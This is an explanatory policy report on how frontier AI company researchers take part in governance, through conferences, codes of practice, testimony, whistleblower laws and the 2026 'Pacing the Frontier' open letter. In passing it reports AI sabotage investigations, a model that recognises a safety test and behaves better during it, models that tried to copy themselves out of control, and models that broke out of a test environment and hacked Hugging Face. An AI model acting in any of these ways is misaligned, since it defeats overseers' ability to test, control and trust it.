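The first Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference took place in Washington, DC, on 31 May and 1 June 2025 and drew more than 150 people, according to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025). FAR.AI organised it with three think tanks. Sessions covered concrete problems, such as how officials enforcing export controls could verify a chip's location. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025) lists 26 speakers. Only one, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, worked at a frontier AI company. The second conference, in March 2026, drew more than 200 people, but none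 of the nine speakers listed in FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) was from a frontier AI company.

The alignment workshop in San Diego in December 2025 looked very different. It brought together more than 300 researchers:

| FAR.AI event | Speakers named | From frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Washington policy conference, 2025 | 26 | 1 (4%) |
| Washington policy conference, 2026 | 9 | 0 |
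| San Diego alignment workshop, 2025 | 37 | 10 (27%) |

The ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This comparison covers only speakers, who are easier to count than listeners, so it may miss company researchers who sat in the audience in Washington. Still, the same organiser attracted many more of them as speakers in San Diego than in Washington. The San Diego workshop took place just before NeurIPS, when many of them were travelling there anyway, and it covered their own work.

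The researchers who attended were not avoiding governance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described how the company spent six months examining whether one of its models might sabotage people's work. The examination involved hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report. Four staff from Britain's AI Security Institute also gave talks, so government testers could hear Bowman first-hand and question him over coffee. The programme also included a conversation with Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser.

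The next workshop took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the ICML conference. Nearly 200 people came, according to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Noam Brown of OpenAI showed that GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on a cybersecurity test, only slightly above its predecessor's 79%, because the older model had spent longer thinking. At equal thinking time, the gap was large. Anyone writing a rule that depends on a test score needs to know this, because a model could pass a test that allows little thinking time and still become dangerous once a user pays for more.

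It is difficult to find a rule that either series changed. At the 2025 policy conference, Congressman Bill Foster called for chips that verify their location, and by the next conference a bill to require this had almost unanimously passed a House committee. But Foster had supported the idea before the first conference, so the event may have helped only by introducing his staff to engineers. FAR.AI publishes recordings of the on-the-record talks, but there is no published account of what officials learned in informal conversations.

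FAR.AI also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Participants first met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At each meeting they talk privately for a few days and then publish a short joint statement. The best-known signatories are professors, including Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Few researchers from the leading American companies have signed.

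Two months after the Beijing meeting proposed its red lines, companies at the Seoul summit promised to define thresholds for unacceptable risk. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks with thresholds in 2023, so the meeting probably didn't supply the idea, though it may have made the idea easier for Chinese scientists to support in public. A few engineers from frontier AI companies could have pointed out the problems with the word "improve" before publication.

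### How comments become rules

Drafting affects rules more directly than workshops do. The European Commission started work on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in September 2024 and divided the participants among four working groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts.

In each round, the chairs published a draft, participants sent written comments and discussed it in meetings, and the chairs decided what to change. The chairs also held separate workshops with companies that make models. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text in July. Participants did not vote on amendments, so the chairs could in principle give more weight to one engineer with a convincing example than to fifty organisations with a standard letter, but they could also ignore the engineer without giving a reason.

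The code's rule on outside testing shows what this process can produce. It expects developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators, except in cases such as a model that closely resembles one already shown to be safe. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Drafters often use a vague word to get past a disagreement. Here, it left companies and evaluators to define "appropriate" in private contracts, where the company has the stronger position.

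Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the participants by job, so outsiders can't tell how many company researchers took part. Companies usually submit comments through policy and legal staff, and a short deadline favours organisations that employ people full-time to read drafts. Engineers probably supplied some of the technical objections without attending the meetings. That works well enough for written comments, but less well when a chair asks how much a proposed test would cost and the policy officer has to call a colleague to find out.

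Formal standards take much longer than the code, which was finished in about eleven months and won the Commission's approval one day before the duties it covers took effect. The European committee writing technical standards for the AI Act started in 2021 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab told the second Washington conference that formal standards tend to be slower because they need broad consensus.

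Experts usually join a European standards committee through a national standards body, and their employers pay for their time. To comment on a draft, members fill in a table with the clause, their objection and their preferred wording, and the committee records its response beside each comment. This suits engineers, who review code in much the same way. But a company researcher would have to follow the committee for years, across several generations of models, to see one clause through to the finished standard. Large companies therefore tend to send standards specialists. Drafts circulate only among members, and the standards bodies own the finished text and usually sell it.

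The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is faster because only companies belong to it. Members fund it and can compare safety methods with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) concluded, in the fourth of its public reports on companies' safety frameworks, that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. Company researchers can contribute to these reports with little risk because their employers have already agreed to the project. Officials should treat each report as a statement of what all the members could accept, which might leave out a method that one member relied on and another found unreliable.

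### Asilomar and the price of a pause

Biologists faced a related problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them working scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

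They sorted experiments by estimated danger and matched each class to a level of containment. They also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, an idea that only people who worked with bacteria were likely to have. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines for its grant-holders in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

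Many of the scientists had a strong personal reason to attend, because the pause had stopped experiments they wanted to run. Under the decision rule, a good outcome was worth a lot to each of them and would come within months. They also knew and respected the organisers. Lawyers at the meeting warned that laboratories could be liable for accidents, which helped persuade those who had doubts.

Most of these conditions are missing in AI. OpenAI paused some of its own training in September 2026, but researchers elsewhere carried on, and nobody has to attend a meeting to resume their experiments. The biologists mostly worked at universities and public institutes, where one funder could enforce the rules, but no public funder has that power over OpenAI or Google. Berg later doubted that the same approach would work once so many scientists had commercial interests.

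A government could recreate the strongest of these incentives by pausing a type of training until engineers and officials agreed on how to test it. Company researchers would attend in large numbers, but they would also have a reason to accept a weak test, since any agreement would let them resume training.

### Pugwash and nuclear testing

The Pugwash conferences worked without a pause in research. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein on the danger of nuclear war. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, with funding from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. They attended as individuals and talked in private. Some had worked on nuclear weapons, including Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project and later ran the conferences for years.

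Their most useful work was on a technical obstacle to a test ban. A country could try to disguise an underground nuclear test as an earthquake, and the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors travelling around to check. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, which could record tremors with few visits from inspectors. Diplomats took up the idea, which narrowed the disagreement, but they never agreed on inspections, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

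Checking whether a company or country is secretly training a powerful model, without exposing its designs, is a similar problem. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many company researchers also share the fear that brought scientists to Pugwash. Getting permission is an obstacle, but Soviet scientists needed their government's approval too. The larger difference is whom the participants could influence. Some Western scientists at Pugwash advised their governments, and the Soviet participants could report to theirs. A company researcher can mostly report to a chief executive, who can change the company's practice but can't sign a treaty.

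### Private meetings and public rules

Critics argue that closed meetings favour insiders. At Asilomar, scientists decided largely among themselves how much risk everyone else would bear, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. The same objection applies to the European Commission's separate workshops for model makers, where companies could explain their difficulties to the chairs without campaigners present to dispute exaggerated claims about cost.

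The case for privacy is that researchers are far less candid when their employer or a journalist may hear them. Soviet scientists, for example, would have been very unlikely to speculate about inspections at a press conference. Field and colleagues gave anonymity by default to the academics and company staff who discussed automated AI research with them. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them, Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

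Privacy is easiest to defend when people are exchanging facts that someone can check later. If an engineer says privately that a safety test stopped working in March, a government institute can run the test. Privacy is much harder to defend when participants are deciding what companies must do. A claim that a rule would cost too much may be honest, but it depends on figures that the company controls, and the people who would bear the risk deserve a chance to answer it.

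A drafting group can hear engineers in private and then publish each change with the reason for it. The comment tables that standards committees already use would work well for this if outsiders could read them. The group could label each comment with the company's name but leave out the engineer's. It would need at least two engineers from each company, since otherwise the company's name would identify the engineer.

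## Accountability through testimony, protected reports and open letters

An engineer who advises a drafting group can explain how a model behaves, but the group cannot make the engineer's company justify what it did with the model. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens uses "forum" to mean a body entitled to demand the explanation, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. A summit or conference usually has no right to demand one.

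Suppose a Google DeepMind researcher gives a conference talk about a safety test that stopped working. The talk explains something, and the audience may ask good questions, but the researcher came voluntarily, chose the subject, and can decline any question by saying the answer is confidential. Listeners may think badly of Google, but they can't make it repair the test. The researcher is the person most likely to suffer for the talk, because a manager may object to it.

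Bovens counts bad publicity as a possible consequence, so a talk that reaches the newspapers comes a little closer to accountability. A parliament or a regulator can also learn from the talk what to ask about.

### Questions for researchers and questions for companies

When an organisation does something wrong, a forum has to decide whom to question. Bovens describes four options: the forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold its leader responsible for everything, hold every member responsible for the whole, or hold each person responsible for their own part. The last seems fairest, but it works badly when many people each contribute a little, which political scientists call the problem of many hands. For example, hundreds of people took part in Anthropic's examination of whether one of its models might sabotage work, and none of them could answer for the whole report, let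 alone the decision to release the model.

Forums would get better answers by sorting their questions beforehand:

| Question | Who can answer |
|---|---|
| How often did the test miss deceptive behaviour? | The researcher who ran it |
| Did anyone warn managers about the result? | The researcher and the managers |
| Why did the published report leave the result out? | The company |
| Why did the company release the model anyway? | The chief executive, or whoever made the decision |
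| Will the company withdraw the model if the problem returns? | The company |

A researcher asked the last three questions can only guess or repeat the company's position. The company then looks open even though nobody with authority has committed to anything. The opposite mistake is to ask a chief executive why the test failed, which produces a simplified version of what an engineer once told them.

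A law could make one person accountable for both kinds of question. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies have had to certify their companies' accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar rule could require a named research executive to certify that a safety report includes every important result. That executive would have a strong reason to question the engineers closely. Companies might give the job to a junior employee who would be easy to blame, so the law would have to specify the rank.

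### Hearings and subpoenas

Committees of the US Congress can subpoena individuals as well as companies, so a committee could order a particular engineer at OpenAI to testify. Refusing can be a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and lying to the committee can carry a longer sentence. A private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a subpoenaed witness from answering, and the committee can hear trade secrets in a closed session.

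Committees have mostly heard from chief executives and former employees, who testified voluntarily. Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, and Dario Amodei did so in July. In September 2024 the same subcommittee held a hearing for insiders. Its four witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and three former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

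William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified to the senators that for long periods, weak access controls would have let hundreds of engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. A chief executive would be unlikely to volunteer such detail, and the claim was specific enough for a senator to put to OpenAI and for an auditor to check. But Saunders had left earlier that year and couldn't say whether the company had since fixed the problem, which a current engineer could have told the senators.

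Current staff who volunteer to testify risk a bad reaction from their employer. Congressional investigators sometimes issue a "friendly" subpoena to a witness who is willing to talk but wants to be able to tell their employer that they had no choice. Under the decision rule, this lowers the expected harm from a bad reaction, because a manager can hardly blame an employee for obeying the law. Some risk remains, since colleagues may suspect that the witness asked for the subpoena.

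A hearing meets more of Bovens's conditions than a conference talk does. The witness has to explain, and the members ask questions and usually pass judgement. It is weaker on consequences, because a committee can't fine a company for a dangerous model or order it to stop training one. It can only embarrass the company, refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, or propose a law that the rest of Congress may reject. Members also get only a few minutes each for questions, and some spend most of that time making a speech.

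### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has much stronger powers over companies. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to judge whether it complies. If that isn't enough, or if the scientific panel has warned of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's software interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

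Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. This relationship has all of Bovens's elements, because the provider must explain itself to a body that can question, judge and punish it.

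Neither article lets the Commission summon a named engineer. The provider must answer, through the people authorised to represent it by law or under its statutes. Authorised lawyers may supply the information on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors. European competition law goes further by letting officials who inspect a company suspected of joining a cartel ask any member of staff to explain facts and documents on the spot.

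The difference matters when a written answer is accurate but incomplete. If the Commission asked why a company had abandoned a safety test, the company's lawyers could truthfully reply that the test no longer distinguished between models. The engineer who ran it might have added that the newest model recognised the test and behaved better during it. An official who had never heard of that problem would have no reason to ask about it. Before demanding access to a model, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's internal testing. It could use that dialogue to ask for the engineers by name, though the Act gives it no power to insist.

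Aiming these powers at companies makes some sense because a fine of hundreds of millions gives the chief executive a reason to change how the company tests its models. A duty on individual engineers might mainly encourage them to write less down.

### A right to warn

Regulators can question a company only about things they suspect. Employees often notice a problem first, and the law can protect them if they report it.

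In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to end non-disparagement agreements, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and let staff criticise them in public while protecting trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

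Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

Companies had good reason to resist the last request. An employee who honestly misjudges a risk could publish something that helps a rival or a hostile government, and the employee decides whether "other channels have failed". Legislators have mostly taken the narrower approach of protecting reports made to particular officials.

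### Who may report what, and to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

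| | California's SB 53 | EU channel and directive | Proposed US federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, former staff, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, dangers to public safety or national security, and security flaws that could allow theft of a model |
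| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer, national authorities or the AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager |
| Remedy for retaliation | A court order against it, plus legal fees | Remedies under national law, including compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who reports such a risk must have reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right. If the company punishes the employee and the case reaches court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have acted the same way without the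 report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

A safety researcher, a pretraining engineer and a contractor who labels data in the same San Francisco office might all see test results suggesting that a model tried to copy itself out of the company's control. SB 53 clearly protects the safety researcher, but it probably does not cover the pretraining engineer. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, but that helps the engineer only if the results point to a breach and not merely to a danger. The contractor has the least protection. The federal bill would cover all three if Congress passes it.

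SB 53's coverage also depends on computing power, since the act applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations, according to Sam McCandlish, but a single model above the threshold brings the whole company under the act. The act would not cover a company that built similarly capable models below that threshold, or the company's staff.

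European law covers more people but may not help those who know most about frontier models. An engineer in California can send a report to the AI Office, but a European court probably could not stop an American company from dismissing that engineer. Researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters are also outside the EU and rely on British law.

For governance forums, the most important limit of these laws is who can receive a protected report. An employee is protected when reporting a danger to the California attorney general, but generally not when reporting it to the UN's scientific panel, a conference or an outside evaluator such as METR. The EU directive does protect some public disclosures, for instance when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but few conference talks would qualify. These laws also don't cover most of what a drafting group wants to know, such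 as a researcher's view that a widely used test is worthless, because it doesn't concern a crime or catastrophe.

There is little evidence yet on how well these laws work. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on the reports received. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies behave well, that internal channels work, or that employees don't trust the law.

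### Pacing the Frontier

People who sign open letters reveal only their opinions, so they need no legal protection for disclosing secrets. The largest open letter from frontier AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

The statement's signatories hope AI could make the future much better, but say this isn't guaranteed. They note that the leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warn that AI's abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. They say society might need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would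 make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Senior signatories came from several rival companies. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, along with Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz noted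 that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The Decoder pointed out that signing did not mean agreeing, and the personal comments range widely even within one company:

| Signatory | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | The world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
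| Joseph Krisciunas, OpenAI | A "conflicted endorsement", from someone firmly opposed to regulatory capture |
| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | Binding regulation is needed now, because voluntary promises are not enough |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The current pace isn't dangerous yet, but the option to slow down is worth having |
| Dawn Song, Meta | Pacing is a heavy-handed measure that may never be necessary, but a crisis is the wrong time to invent it |

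Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted a much clearer definition of "pacing".

These people could sign the same text because it left their disagreements open. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it understated the danger. He argued that a phrase such as "address emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to the destruction of humanity, depending on the reader. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The drawback for legislators is that the letter offers more than a thousand signatures in support of studying a brake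 but no guidance on when to use it.

### Counting the signatures

A plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made on the first day lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 are named and 267 (23.5%) are anonymous. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the same total that evening. The copy lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other companies.

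The number of signatories rose to 1,171, then to 1,224 the next day and later to 1,293. By 2 August it had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). About 86% of them had signed by the end of the first day. Employees had circulated the text privately before publication (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), so most of the support came through colleagues rather than publicity.

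The signatories include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer as well as company researchers, and many gave no job title. "Member of technical staff", a title that OpenAI and Anthropic use widely, can cover anything from inventing training methods to maintaining servers. Headlines such as the one on Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* therefore overstated the number of researchers by describing every signatory as one.

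Estimates of the share of staff who signed are rough. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than twice the roughly 4,000 that Jacobs had reported earlier. With the lower number, OpenAI's share would be almost 9%, close to Anthropic's. The Google DeepMind figure is also unreliable, because some of the signatories work in other parts of Google.

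Readers may doubt that anonymous signatories exist. The first-day copy lists an employer for each anonymous entry but includes no explanation of how anyone checked it. Organisers of such letters commonly send a confirmation link to a work email address or ask to see a staff badge, and then keep the name private. A link is quick but leaves a record on the employer's servers, so a nervous employee may prefer to show a badge.

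A small piece of evidence suggests that the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* knew whom they were listing. An OpenAI employee well known online as "roon" signed with a real name, and wrote that the organisers printed the pseudonym because it was "cooler". The public still has to trust the organisers, who had help from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Even if all 267 anonymous entries were false, 867 named people would remain, and colleagues would quickly notice an invented name.

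Anonymity also let people say things that may be awkward at work. An unnamed Anthropic employee described talking to politicians who suspected that claims about AI's abilities were marketing, while people inside the companies debated whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or in four. An official would learn more from that comment if they could ask the employee questions. A trusted go-between could pass on questions and answers without revealing the employee's name, as the AI Office's reporting channel already does.

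### Low cost or little independence

The letter seems to show that company researchers will engage with governance when it takes little time, the risk is low and their colleagues join in. At the $8,000 a day used in the earlier example, the ten minutes a researcher spends signing are worth about $170, compared with $40,000 for a week at a summit. If signing carried no risk, a researcher who values a better rule at $5 million would sign for a one in 29,000 chance of bringing it about. The risk was small for employees whose own bosses also signed.

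A more sceptical reading is that employees simply backed their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and 76% of the first-day signatories worked for one of them. Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause, so its staff were repeating company policy. The companies also had a commercial reason to want an orderly system. Nolan reported that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another, with few published rules.

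OpenAI's role in drafting the petition is unclear because two Axios articles report Sam Altman's account of it differently. Altman spoke to reporters on Capitol Hill the day after the petition was published. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports him saying that OpenAI helped shape the language, while *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI researchers did. Neither article quotes his exact words. If executives or policy staff edited the petition, it is partly a company document, but if a few researchers did so on their own account, Altman was taking credit for their work.

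Several facts suggest that the letter expressed more than company policy. On the first day, 253 signatories came from Google and Meta, which had not endorsed it. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary. Some signatories also used their comments to criticise their own employer. One, writing as Swante Scholz of Google, said "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Jacob Coxon, another signatory, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later and posted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a signatory who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

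An employer's support probably still increased the number of signatures substantially. When The Decoder reported on the open letter about the Pentagon's terms early in 2026, nearly 50 OpenAI employees had signed it, compared with 330 on the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*. The subjects differ and the earlier count came soon after publication, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people finding it easier to sign something their leaders have signed.

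The comments are a better guide to who might do more. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories wrote one. Writing a reasoned opinion under one's own name takes more effort than adding a signature and carries more risk, including being misquoted. Shivam's article, for example, attributes a comment by Laura Weidinger of Google to Dawn Song. Organisers looking for engineers to join a drafting group could start with those 70 people, whose comments also show which of them disagree.

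Other signatories who were already active in governance include Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who attended The Curve; Mary Phuong, who spoke at the first Washington policy conference; and Neel Nanda, who had signed the Right to Warn letter. Jasmine Wang signed two months before OpenAI dismissed her. Only a few of the 867 signatories are familiar names, which suggests that the letter also reached many people with no public record of work on governance.

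### Washington's answer

Politicians soon began quoting the open letter. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies about models that had escaped their control, and reminded them that their own top scientists had called for a safety mechanism. Sanders called this "a pause button", a blunter phrase than any in the open letter. Sanders's letter brings the signatories' warning closer to Bovens's model, because an elected official was using it to demand an explanation from the people in charge, although no single senator can compel a reply.

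On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a joint statement in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked all frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The framework resembles what Schulman had wanted, but it could conflict with competition law, a problem that Stephanie Chan of Google had raised in a comment on the letter.

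The letter was addressed to the federal government, which mostly said no. Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials in July. On 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China would not. A few days later Amodei, Altman and Musk called for the industry to slow down, and President Trump rejected the idea. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

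Officials were more divided in private. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressing for more scrutiny of AI, while the investor David Sacks argued for light oversight. A plan for an industry-funded regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Musk told the president of their concerns. Musk had publicly backed a slowdown, and 62 of Zuckerberg's employees had signed the letter on its first day.

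Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. According to Axios, OpenAI was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at the company and signed the letter, acknowledged that it did not have one yet. Such a policy and an audit law are poor substitutes for each other, because the law would let an outsider check whether OpenAI followed the policy.

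On 20 September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Fox News that companies worried about their own technology could stop without anyone forcing them. The letter had already addressed this with its premise that a company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on.

Trump responded to the loss of control itself by announcing an "AI Force" to coordinate action when AI systems escape control, according to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology site citing Business Insider. It would act after an incident, but the signatories wanted tools to prevent one. Kratsios also said that talks with China on avoiding shared risks were essential and could be productive. By late September, his statement was the closest the government had publicly come to the international effort the employees had requested.
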